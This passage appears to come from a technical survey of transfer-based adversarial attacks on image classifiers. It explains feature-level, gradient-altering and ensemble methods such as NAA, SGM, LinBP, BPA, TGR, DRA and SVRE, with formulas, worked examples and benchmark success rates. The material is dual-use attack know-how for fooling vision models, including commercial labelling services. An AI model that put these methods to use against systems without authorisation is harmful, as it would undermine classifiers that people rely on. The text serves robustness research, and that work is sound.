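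$$A_j = \sum_i x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(\alpha x) \, \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) \, d\alpha$$

The first derivative measures how the output changes with the feature, and the second measures how the feature changes with pixel value $i$. The attributions in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output for a black image.

Calculating this exactly would take nearly a million gradients at each brightness level. Zhang, Wu and colleagues assume that the two derivatives vary independently along the path, which lets them average each one separately:

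$$A_j \approx \big(h_j(x) - h_j(0)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\left(\tfrac{m}{n}x\right)$$

They compute a gradient at each of 30 brightness levels. Suppose a feature rises from 0 on the black image to 4 on the full-brightness image, and its gradients at three brightness levels are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01. The average gradient is 0.27, so the attribution is 4 × 0.27 = 1.08. Using only the last gradient would give 0.04, and the feature would have little effect on the attack.

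The attack, NAA, then holds the averaged gradients fixed and changes the activations to lower the total attribution. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried giving more weight to positive or negative attributions, and to large or small ones, but equal treatment worked best. With equal treatment, NAA's loss has the same form as FIA's: a fixed weight times each activation, plus a constant. The main difference is that NAA averages its gradients over darkened copies and FIA over masked ones.

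Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared both attacks with MI-FGSM at the standard settings. The table gives success rates in per cent. The adversarially trained target is the hardest to fool of the five they tested.

| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 41.1 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | 32.7 | 71.6 | 77.1 |
| Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained | 8.1 | 20.0 | 31.5 |
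| ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | 54.1 | 83.0 | 85.9 |
| ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained | 12.4 | 29.3 | 46.7 |

NAA's success rate is only a few points higher than FIA's on ordinary networks but much higher on the adversarially trained one. FIA and NAA each compute about 30 gradients for the weights and ten for the steps, far fewer than the 210 that variance tuning computes.

### Choosing the layer

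All these attacks target a particular layer, and the choice of layer affects the results considerably. Of the three original papers, only Huang and colleagues' gives a way to choose it without testing images on other models. They run ILA on each candidate layer and measure, throughout the surrogate, how many times larger the new feature change is than the guide's. They then choose the latest layer at which the attack still produces a peak. A peak means that the first attack left room for a larger change.

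For the ResNet-18 surrogate, this rule picked the fifth of seven candidate layers, which was also the best layer against all three targets when the guide came from MI-FGSM. For GoogLeNet, the chosen layer left one target with 34.5% accuracy, compared with 33.2% for the best layer. The largest gap between the chosen layer and the best one was about seven points, when the guide came from an optimiser-based attack.

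ILA still beat I-FGSM at every intermediate layer of ResNet-18, but by less when the layer was poorly chosen. Attacking the last candidate layer fooled the surrogate most, reducing its accuracy to 2.3%, compared with 11.3% for the layer that transferred best. Huang and colleagues think the last layers follow the surrogate's own decision boundary too closely, because the remaining computation is almost linear. They tested this by adding three layers near the end of the network. Transfer fell less at late layers when the added layers had non-linear functions between them, which fits the explanation.

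FIA and NAA choose which layer to attack by trial and error. Wang, Guo and colleagues shortlisted middle layers and compared their results, apparently including success on the target models, which a real attacker wouldn't know. For a ResNet-152, they chose the end of the second of its four blocks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues chose the same layer, and in their test on Inception-v3, attacks on middle layers transferred better than attacks on shallow or deep ones. They suggest that attacking shallow layers had too little influence on the output, while attacking deep layers overfitted to the surrogate.

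"Use a middle layer" is still vague advice. Even for Inception-v3, ILA's ImageNet test used an earlier layer than FIA and NAA did.

### The re-test from a ResNet-50

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran these attacks on the common ImageNet test, along with several successors:

- RPA keeps FIA's loss but masks patches of various sizes when it computes the weights.
- DANAA replaces NAA's straight path from black to the image with a curved one.
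- BFA calculates its weights from images partway through an I-FGSM attack, to play down features specific to the surrogate, and treats positive and negative features differently.
- P2FA repeatedly perturbs the features themselves, guided by their importance, and then looks for pixels that produce the perturbed features.

The success rates, in per cent, are:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
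|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| ILA | 98.7 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 33.4 | 12.8 |
| FIA | 98.0 | 71.2 | 65.8 | 40.2 | 12.6 |
| NAA | 84.7 | 61.6 | 58.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 |
| DANAA | 96.8 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 69.9 | 23.4 |
| RPA | 95.1 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 76.3 | 35.9 |
| ILPD | 97.9 | 87.4 | 85.8 | 72.2 | 44.6 |
| BFA | 98.4 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 84.8 | 52.7 |
| P2FA | 100.0 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 84.0 | 43.7 |

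ILA and FIA gain 11 to 13 points over plain MI-FGSM on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, but both do slightly worse than it on ViT. NAA gains about four points on VGG-16 and five on ViT. On Inception-v3, none of the three beats MI-FGSM by more than three points, while ILPD, BFA and P2FA score roughly twice as high as MI-FGSM with the same surrogate.

P2FA nearly matches OPS, the best image-transformation attack, on VGG-16 (97.9% against 98.8%), but succeeds less than half as often as OPS on ViT. BFA does better than P2FA on ViT but is well behind MEF, the strongest update rule, which reaches 68.4%. Perhaps convolutional networks share features mostly with other convolutional networks.

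*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses features from vision transformers trained without labels to train a network that produces perturbations. In the benchmark, this attack fooled ViT on 56.3% of images and VGG-16 on 90.3%. Features learned through a different kind of training can evidently transfer, at least when an attack targets them directly.

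### Why the original gains shrank

The choice of baseline explains much of the difference for ILA. Its largest gains were over I-FGSM, and its gains over MI-FGSM were modest from the start. The benchmark compares it with MI-FGSM, so an improvement of about 11 points on two convolutional targets is unsurprising.

This explanation doesn't work for FIA and NAA, whose original papers also used MI-FGSM as the baseline, with the same budget and number of steps. The surrogate may be the reason, since Wang, Guo and colleagues got their best results from VGG-16 and suggest that smaller networks make better surrogates. But FIA also worked well with their ResNet-152, raising the success rate against Inception-v3 from 57.2% to 85.3%. That is a gain of 28 points, compared with under three from the benchmark's ResNet-50. So FIA doesn't work badly with ResNets in general, but something about this particular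 ResNet-50 may not suit it.

The choice of layer seems a more likely cause. The original papers tuned it for each surrogate, and the benchmark lists its settings only in its code. NAA's success rate on its own surrogate was 84.7% in the benchmark, compared with 98.2% on the ResNet-152 in the original paper. A layer that is too shallow could explain this gap, because its features have less influence on the output, but so could a difference in the implementation.

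The weights might also explain the low scores. RPA uses FIA's loss with weights from patch masks, and on Inception-v3 it reaches 76.3%, compared with 40.2% for FIA. If the benchmark ran both on the same layer, the layer can't explain FIA's poor result, and masking scattered pixels must have produced poor weights for this surrogate. If it used different layers, the comparison mixes the effects of layer and weights. Running FIA and RPA on each of ResNet-50's four blocks would separate the two. Without that test, the low scores are better evidence that FIA and NAA are sensitive to their settings than that attacking features doesn't work.

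## Experiments on changing the surrogate's gradients

The attacks in this section mostly keep the cross-entropy loss and change its gradient, either by altering how the surrogate computes it or by retraining the surrogate. Feature-level attacks change the loss but compute its gradient exactly.

A network computes its scores in a forward pass, one layer at a time. The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies the layers' derivatives together until it reaches the pixels. An attacker who has the surrogate can alter any of those derivatives without changing the forward pass. MI-FGSM can then use the result in place of the true gradient of the surrogate's loss.

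### Favouring the skip connections

ResNet-50 and its relatives consist of residual blocks. Each block passes its input $z_i$ through a few layers, called the branch $f_{i+1}$, and adds the result to the input: $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$. The skip connection is the route that carries the input past the branch unchanged. A block's derivative is therefore the derivative of the branch plus 1, where the 1 comes from the skip connection.

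Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, introduced the skip gradient method (SGM), which multiplies every branch derivative by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1. Over $L$ blocks the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_L} \prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

and γ = 1 gives the true gradient.

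If three blocks have branches with a derivative of 2 each, the true product is (1 + 2) × (1 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 27. Expanding this gives 1 for the route that uses only skip connections, 6 for the routes through one branch, 12 for those through two, and 8 for the route through all three. With a decay factor of 0.5, the product is (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 8, and the four amounts are 1, 3, 3 and 1. The share of the skip-only route rises from 1/27 to 1/8, while the share of the route through all three branches falls from 8/27 to 1/8. The drop from 27 to 8 doesn't matter in itself, because the attack uses only signs. But in a real network the derivatives are matrices, so changing the shares also changes the gradient's direction.

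In a first test with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-19 target, Wu, Wang and colleagues manually left the last two residual branches out of backpropagation, which raised I-FGSM's success rate from 52.52% to 62.10%. In the main tests, with a ResNet-152 surrogate, SGM raised a similar ten-step attack's success rate on Inception-v3 from 26.6% to 57.2%, while MI-FGSM reached 50.2%. SGM requires no extra gradient computations.

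The gain was about six points with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, which has few blocks, and 29 points with DenseNet-201, which has about 30 times as many skip connections as ResNet-152. This fits the idea that skip connections cause the gain, although the networks also differ in other ways.

Too much decay makes the images transfer less well. The gains stopped at a factor of about 0.5 on DenseNets and about 0.2 on ResNets. Wu, Wang and colleagues think that skip connections preserve low-level features, which transfer well, but that an attack also needs some of the class information in the branches. The best factor depended much more on the surrogate than on the target, so an attacker can tune it against a second model of their own.

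### Ignoring the ReLU cut-off

Most convolutional networks apply a function called ReLU after each layer. It leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the backward pass discards any gradient that reaches a unit whose input was negative.

Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, started from Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial images transfer because networks are nearly linear. If so, images made on a more linear surrogate should transfer better. They took a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and removed every ReLU from its last two blocks. With a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, I-FGSM's success on a wide ResNet rose from 64.3% to 76.7%, although the surrogate had become less accurate. FGSM's success fell from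 39.5% to 28.7%. Retraining the altered surrogate for a while raised I-FGSM's success to 91.4%, but longer retraining lowered it again.

Their attack, linear backpropagation (LinBP), avoids the loss of accuracy by keeping the ReLUs in the forward pass and ignoring them only on the way back. Let $W_k$ to $W_d$ be the weights of the later layers, and let each $M$ be a mask with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The two backward passes multiply

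$$\text{ordinary: } W_d M_{d-1} W_{d-1} \cdots M_k W_k \qquad \text{LinBP: } W_d W_{d-1} \cdots W_k$$

On the same test LinBP reached 91.6% with no retraining at all.

In residual blocks, removing the masks makes the branch gradients larger, so the skip connections carry a smaller share of the gradient, whereas SGM increases that share. LinBP corrects for this by rescaling each branch gradient to the length it would have with the masks. If a branch's gradient has length 2 with the masks and 5 without them, LinBP multiplies it by 0.4.

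On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same budget for each method, I-FGSM fooled five other convolutional networks on 22.2% of images on average, SGM on 32.0% and LinBP on 46.2%. Combining LinBP and SGM raised the average to 52.0%, so their effects don't fully overlap.

### Smoothing the cut-offs

LinBP treats a unit that is barely off in the same way as one that is far from switching on. Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, replace the ReLU's derivative with a smooth curve that distinguishes between them. Their backward propagation attack (BPA) uses the derivative of a related function, SiLU:

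$$\sigma(z)\,\big(1 + z\,(1 - \sigma(z))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here are three invented units, with the gradient that each backward pass lets through:

| Input to the unit | Gradient arriving | Ordinary | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (on) | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2.08 |
| −0.2 (barely off) | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.20 |
| −5 (far off) | +4 | 0 | +4 | −0.11 |

A small change to the image could switch the second unit on, so its gradient is useful to the attacker. The third unit will probably stay off, yet it has the largest effect of the three under LinBP.

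BPA also changes max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small window. The ordinary backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value. BPA divides it among all the values in the window in proportion to $e^{tz}$, where $z$ is the value and $t = 10$ for a ResNet-50. If a window holds 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the first value gets 73% of the gradient, the second gets 27%, and the others get almost nothing.

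Wang, Tong and He argue that the zeros in these derivatives "truncate" the gradient and that this harms transfer. In one test they deleted parts of a ResNet-50's gradient at random, and transfer got worse. This is weak evidence about ReLU, since random deletions would damage almost any gradient. In a more informative test, they replaced a growing share of the zeros with ones, and transfer improved. The best share was 100% for ReLU, which is essentially LinBP, and about 30% for max-pooling.

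The results support smoothing. The tests used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 8/255, and images that every target classified correctly. MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 26.2% of these images, MI-FGSM with LinBP on 35.9%, and MI-FGSM with BPA on 47.6%. BPA's ReLU change alone reached 41.5%, and its max-pooling change alone reached 34.2%, even though ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer.

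### Random variants of one network

SGM, LinBP and BPA alter the gradient in a fixed way. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, instead make random changes to the surrogate itself, which affect the forward pass too. They call the resulting variants ghost networks because nobody trains or stores them. There are two ways to make one:

- In a network without residual blocks, dropout sets a random share Λ of the values in each layer to zero and divides the rest by 1 − Λ, which keeps their expected size the same.
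- In a residual network, each skip connection gets a random multiplier between 1 − Λ and 1 + Λ.

Li, Bai and colleagues chose Λ so that the variants lost about ten percentage points of accuracy. Λ was 0.22 for a ResNet-50 but only 0.006 for Inception-v3.

The attack draws a new variant at every step, so ten steps use ten variants and still take ten gradients. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, average success on the other networks was:

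| Surrogate used | Gradients per image | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 10 | 16.3 | 29.4 |
| One variant throughout | 10 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| A new variant at each step | 10 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Ten new variants at each step | 100 | 35.9 | 50.6 |

A single ghost network is a much worse surrogate than the original network. The benefit comes entirely from using many of them, as it does with transformed copies of the image. Unlike an ensemble of separately trained models, ghost networks require no extra training. In Wang, Tong and He's comparison, though, they raised MI-FGSM's success on Inception-v3 by less than four points, the smallest gain of the four attacks tested.

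### Gradients inside a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every block, an attention layer computes a weight for each pair of tokens and uses these weights to replace each token with a weighted average of values computed from all the tokens. The output is $AV$, where $A$ is the matrix of attention weights and $V$ is the matrix of values.

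A perturbation can change an attention layer's output in two ways. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to values of 4 and 1, for an output of 3.1. The attacker can lower the output by reducing the values, or by shifting the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 2.2. The ordinary gradient includes both effects. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat the weights as constants during backpropagation, so the gradient includes only the effect of changing the values. They call the attack Pay No Attention (PNA), and argue that attention patterns are highly specific to one model.

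One experiment used I-FGSM on a ViT and skipped the attention gradients in different combinations of its 12 blocks. The attack's success rate on other models ranged from 29.9% with all the attention gradients kept to 42.5% with all of them skipped.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, remove extreme gradients instead. In each channel of a layer, their attack, TGR, sets the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest token gradients to zero. If five tokens have gradients of +0.2, −0.1, +5.0, +0.3 and −4.0 and $k$ is 1, TGR sets +5.0 and −4.0 to zero. Inside the attention layers, it does the same to whole rows and columns that contain extreme entries. It also scales down the remaining gradients. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 8.8 points over the best earlier attack on vision transformers,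 and 6.2 points on convolutional networks.

A more recent attack, LL2S, combines several changes to the transformer. It thins out the attention, reorders the attention heads (the parallel units that compute the weights) and adds tokens that help keep the features stable, and it learns how to combine these changes while the attack runs. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues report these success rates with ViT as the surrogate:

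| Attack | PiT | Swin | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA, changing random patches at each step | 55.8 | 64.2 | 47.3 | 69.3 |
| TGR | 61.3 | 75.1 | 57.9 | 80.3 |
| LL2S | 80.6 | 92.7 | 76.8 | 90.1 |

These figures don't include a plain MI-FGSM attack from ViT as a baseline, so they rank the attacks but don't show how much each one adds. All three fool VGG-16, a convolutional network, more often than PiT, a transformer like the surrogate. A target's fragility can evidently matter more than whether it belongs to the surrogate's family.

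### Fine-tuning the surrogate to follow the data

In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) change the surrogate's weights. They reason that all classifiers struggle with images unlike their training data, so an attack should move a photograph of a dog away from the region where dog photographs are common, rather than just across one model's decision boundary.

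The direction to move in depends on $\nabla_x \log p(x|y)$, which points towards more typical images of class $y$. Nobody knows this gradient for real photographs. Zhu, Chen and colleagues fine-tune the surrogate so that its own gradient, $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x)$, comes close to it, and then run an ordinary attack. They call this the distribution-relevant attack (DRA). The aim is to minimise the average squared distance between the two gradients. Integration by parts removes the unknown one and leaves

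$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x)\|_2^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\text{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y|x)\big)$$

plus a constant. The second term is a sum of second derivatives, which they estimate with one random vector per image.

A one-dimensional case shows why this works. Suppose a class follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the gradient we want is $-x$, and suppose the surrogate's gradient is $-ax$. The first term is $a^2$ and the second is $-2a$. Their sum is lowest at $a = 1$, which makes the surrogate's gradient $-x$, even though neither term contains the gradient we want.

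The fine-tuning also includes the usual classification loss. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took 20 passes through the ImageNet training set at eight hours each on one graphics card, or 160 hours in total. Attacks that use the fine-tuned surrogate need no more gradients than before. With the ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, DRA fooled ViT on 58.5% of images, compared with 3.8% for the same attack without fine-tuning and 18.8% for SGM.

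The explanation is less certain than the result. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of $\log p(y|x)$ equals the gradient of $\log p(x|y)$ minus the gradient of $\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the density of images across all classes. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have the gradient that DRA aims for only where $p(x)$ is flat. The first term in DRA's formula also penalises large gradients, and Demontis and colleagues found that smoother models make better surrogates anyway. Zhu, Chen and colleagues show that a detector of unusual images rates DRA's images as more unusual than those from an ordinary attack. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit a surrogate that transfers better only because it is smoother.

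### Results from a ResNet-50

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks for convolutional surrogates on the common ImageNet test. These are the success rates in per cent, with the average over all thirteen models:

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | AT | DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| SGM | 73.2 | 45.9 | 18.9 | 41.3 | 15.0 | 46.5 |
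| LinBP | 87.7 | 47.5 | 18.9 | 41.3 | 17.1 | 46.6 |
| BPA | 96.9 | 84.9 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 66.5 |
| DRA | 96.8 | 95.0 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 86.4 |

The benchmark's lead author also led the work on BPA.

BPA and DRA are tied on VGG-16 but 34 points apart on ViT. SGM and LinBP each improve on MI-FGSM by only 4.4 points on ViT. BPA matches the block-shuffling attack BSR on VGG-16 with a twentieth of the gradients, although BSR does better on ViT. DRA is the only attack in the table that clearly affects the adversarially trained model, AT. It fools AT on 70.8% of images, compared with 60.9% for OPS, the strongest image-transformation attack.

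Ghost networks fool VGG-16 on 77.4% of images and ViT on 18.2%. Wang and colleagues list them with attacks that use four surrogates, including VGG-16. The other attacks in that group fool VGG-16 on at least 95% of images, so the ghost networks probably came from ResNet-50 alone.

Two other attacks help to explain DRA's lead. IAA is also meant to align the surrogate's gradient with the data, but it replaces ReLU with a smoother function and rescales the branches instead of retraining. It reaches only 19.5% on ViT. Model Alignment fine-tunes the surrogate to match a second network's predictions and reaches 38.4%. So fine-tuning seems to help even when it isn't meant to align the gradient with the data, but that alignment, or the smoothing that comes with it, adds a lot more.

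### Why a less faithful gradient can transfer better

Altering the gradient helps partly because the true gradient becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows and units switch on and off. An altered gradient can then work better even against the surrogate. In Guo, Li and Chen's CIFAR-10 test, FGSM fooled its own surrogate on 66.7% of images with the true gradient and on 92.5% with LinBP's. SGM also improved FGSM on the surrogate, except at budgets below about two pixel levels, where the true gradient is still accurate.

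This can't explain much of the gain for iterative attacks, which recompute the gradient at every step and already fool the surrogate almost every time. Their problem is that they follow the surrogate's gradient, which differs from the target's. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4, 0) and the target's is (3, 0, 4), so they share only the first component. The cosine between them is 0.36. Halving the surrogate's second component gives (3, 2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.94 with the original surrogate gradient and 0.50 with the target's. This makes the attack slightly worse against the surrogate and clearly better against the target. Halving the shared component instead would lower the cosine with the target's gradient to 0.21.

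An attacker can't see which part of the surrogate's gradient is shared with the target model, so each method relies on a guess. PNA treats the gradient through attention as specific to the surrogate, SGM treats residual branches as more specific to it than skip connections, and TGR treats extreme gradient values as specific to it. Results with ghost networks suggest that random alterations don't help on their own, since a single altered network did worse than the original and only averaging over many did better.

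Wang, Tong and He's theory of truncation doesn't cover all these cases. BPA restores gradient that the network would have deleted, while PNA and TGR delete gradient that it would have kept. Both changes improve transfer, so the total amount of gradient that survives doesn't determine how well an attack transfers. Both could work by weakening interactions between parts of the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simplified LinBP produces weaker interactions than an ordinary iterative attack, and Wei, Chen and colleagues expect the same of PNA because it stops the attack from exploiting links between patches. However, LinBP's forward and backward passes belong to two different functions, so the curvature matrix in the proof isn't the curvature of any loss that the attack maximizes.

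## Experiments on attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker with one surrogate can't tell which parts of its gradient the target shares. A second surrogate gives some evidence, because an image change that raises the loss of two different networks is more likely to raise the loss of a third. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) proposed this hypothesis in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* and built the first attacks on an ensemble, a group of surrogates attacked together.

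A small calculation shows why attacking several surrogates at once might work. Suppose every model's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and the private parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. A single surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.10 with the target's. Averaging four surrogates' gradients leaves the shared part at 1 but shrinks the private part to 1.5, which raises the cosine to 0.18. With 64 surrogates the cosine is 0.30, and it can never exceed 0.32 because the target's gradient has a private part too.

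Liu and colleagues used five networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They attacked four networks at a time and tested the resulting images on the fifth. Images made on a single network reduced the others' accuracy to between 5% and 39%, while images made on four reduced the fifth's to 6% at most. Attacking four networks also required smaller changes to the images, with a root-mean-square of about 17 pixel levels instead of 23, which is still more than the now standard limit of 16/255 allows.

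The gain was clearest for targeted attacks. When images were made on a single surrogate, another network gave the chosen label to at most 4% of them. When they were made on four surrogates, the fifth network gave the chosen label to 11% to 46%. The four-surrogate perturbations were larger, at about 30 levels, but enlarging the single-surrogate perturbations hadn't helped. Some of the images made on several surrogates also fooled Clarifai, a commercial labelling service.

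The five networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular to one another, even though their decision boundaries lay close together. This is consistent with each gradient having a small component that the networks share and a large component specific to its own network.

### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

An attacker can combine $K$ surrogates at three points in the calculation. Let $w_k$ be the weight on surrogate $k$, usually $1/K$, and let $l_k$ be its logits and $p_k$ its probabilities. The combined loss for the correct label $y$ is one of

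$$\text{probabilities: } -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y) \qquad \text{logits: } -\log \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k\Big)_y \qquad \text{losses: } -\sum_k w_k \log p_k(y)$$

Liu and colleagues' formula averages probabilities, and Dong and colleagues introduced the other two along with MI-FGSM.

Suppose two surrogates classify a photograph of a dog as either "dog" or "cat", and an untargeted attack is partway through. Surrogate A has logits of 4.6 for dog and 0 for cat, so it still gives dog a probability of 99%. Surrogate B has logits of 0 for dog and 2.2 for cat, so it gives dog only 10% and is already fooled. The last two columns show how fast the combined loss rises as each surrogate's logit for dog falls.

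| What the attack averages | Combined loss | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 1.16 | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| Probabilities | 0.61 | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| Logits | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Averaging losses gives B 90 times as much weight, even though the attack has already succeeded there. Averaging probabilities reduces the ratio to about nine, and averaging logits weights the two surrogates equally. This may be why Dong and colleagues got the best results from logits. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) and many other papers have averaged logits since. However, a surrogate whose logits have a larger scale will still dominate the average.

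### Making the surrogates agree

Xiong and colleagues measured very low cosines between their surrogates' gradients, and argued that a plain average overfits to the particular ensemble. Their attack, SVRE, borrows a technique for reducing noise in network training. At each of the ten usual steps it does the following:

1. It computes the average gradient over all the surrogates at the current image.
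2. It starts a trial copy of the image and picks one surrogate at random.
3. It measures how much that surrogate's gradient has changed between the current image and the trial copy, and adds the change to the average gradient.
4. It moves the trial copy using the result, with momentum, and repeats from the random choice 16 times (for four surrogates).
5. It updates the real image with the gradient that the trial copy accumulated.

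If the average gradient for a pixel value is +0.2 and the chosen surrogate's gradient has gone from +0.9 to +0.6, the corrected gradient is 0.2 + (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.1. Only the change in the surrogate's gradient is added to the average, so the large starting value of +0.9, which is specific to that surrogate, cancels out.

In tests with three surrogates and a fourth network as the target, SVRE raised MI-FGSM's average success from 84.1% to 93.6%. With four surrogates and three adversarially trained networks as targets, the average rose from 44.0% to 54.2%. But SVRE computes 36 gradients per step, while plain averaging computes four. Xiong and colleagues ran the plain attack for more steps, up to the same total of 360 gradients, and its transfer got worse, so extra steps don't explain the gain. They didn't test whether the plain attack would have caught up by using those gradients on noisy or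 transformed copies of the image, which help a single surrogate a great deal.

*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) describes AdaEA, which makes a trial image from each surrogate's gradient, tests it on the other surrogates, and gives more weight to the surrogates whose images transfer best. AdaEA then multiplies the combined gradient, entry by entry, by a filter that removes the parts on which the surrogates disagree.

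The common weakness attack (CWA) looks for an adversarial image that lies in a flat region of the loss and close to every surrogate's best adversarial image. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives these two criteria by approximating each model's loss with a quadratic around that model's nearest best adversarial image, where the loss reaches a local maximum. Under this approximation, how far an image's loss falls below that maximum depends on how sharply the loss curves there and how far away the image is. CWA first takes a small step that weakens the attack, as other flatness-seeking attacks do. It then takes a small step up each surrogate's loss in turn and uses the total movement as its update.

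Visiting surrogates in turn differs slightly from averaging them, because the second gradient comes from an image that the first has already moved. With steps of size β, gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, and curvature matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$, the total movement averaged over both orders is approximately

$$\beta(g_1 + g_2) + \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2) = \beta(g_1 + g_2) + \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\nabla(g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

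The last term moves the image towards places where the two gradients agree. Chen and colleagues justify this with a theorem in which the negative of the gradients' dot products is an upper bound on the squared distance to the surrogates' best points. As stated, the bound makes sense only where the surrogates' gradients cancel out, because it would be negative where they agree, and a squared distance can't be negative. Their experiments covered 31 target models, and CWA's largest gains over plain averaging were on defended models.

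### Letting the surrogates differ

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, argue against suppressing disagreement between surrogates, because when the target belongs to another family, this discards directions that only one surrogate shares with it. With four surrogates, their attack, SMER, takes 16 inner steps. Each step follows the unmodified gradient of one surrogate, and SMER uses all four in random order before repeating any. At every inner step, it also adjusts the surrogates' weights in the ensemble to increase the ensemble's loss. Tang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the update is ordinary gradient descent on those weights.

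With two convolutional networks and two small vision transformers as surrogates, SVRE raised MI-FGSM's success on convolutional targets from 81.8% to 85.4% but lowered it on transformers from 78.5% to 74.8%. SMER reached 90.8% on convolutional targets and 88.4% on transformers. This supports the objection to SVRE, though SMER uses about four times as many gradients as plain averaging. AdaEA also filters out disagreement, but it raised success on both families, so suppressing disagreement isn't always harmful.

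Tang and colleagues also varied which surrogates the ensemble contained. These are average success rates, in per cent, with MI-FGSM as the base:

| Four surrogates | AdaEA, convolutional targets | AdaEA, transformers | SMER, convolutional targets | SMER, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional | 78.9 | 42.9 | 91.4 | 51.6 |
| All transformers | 61.9 | 88.0 | 80.0 | 98.3 |
| Two of each | 74.2 | 71.6 | 85.8 | 83.4 |

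On transformer targets, replacing two convolutional surrogates with transformers gained about 30 points with either AdaEA or SMER, while switching from AdaEA to SMER gained 9 to 12. The choice of surrogates seems to matter more than the method of combining them. The comparison somewhat favors the transformer ensembles, because the three transformer targets are larger versions of networks in the ensemble. Gu and colleagues describe another kind of mixture, LEA2, which combines standard, weakly robust and robust surrogates.

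### Many surrogates from one training run

*ViT EnsembleAttack* (2025) points out that SVRE, AdaEA and SMER all work with a fixed set of surrogates. Someone has to train those networks, and for an unusual dataset there may be no pretrained ones to download. Ghost networks avoid the need to train several networks by randomly altering one to produce variants. Three other methods get their variants from training.

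LGV (large geometric vicinity) starts with a trained network, trains it further at a high learning rate so that its weights keep changing, and saves copies along the way. The attack uses the copies one at a time in random order. MBA (more Bayesian attack) fine-tunes the surrogate once to estimate a probability distribution over its weights, draws several networks from that distribution, and raises their average loss.

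Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, use copies saved during ordinary training. They reason that a network first learns patterns that any classifier of those images needs, and later learns details of its own training set. They measure the second stage by the accuracy gap $a_t$, the training accuracy of copy $t$ minus its validation accuracy, and give each copy an importance of

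$$p_t = \frac{e^{-k a_t}}{\sum_j e^{-k a_j}}$$

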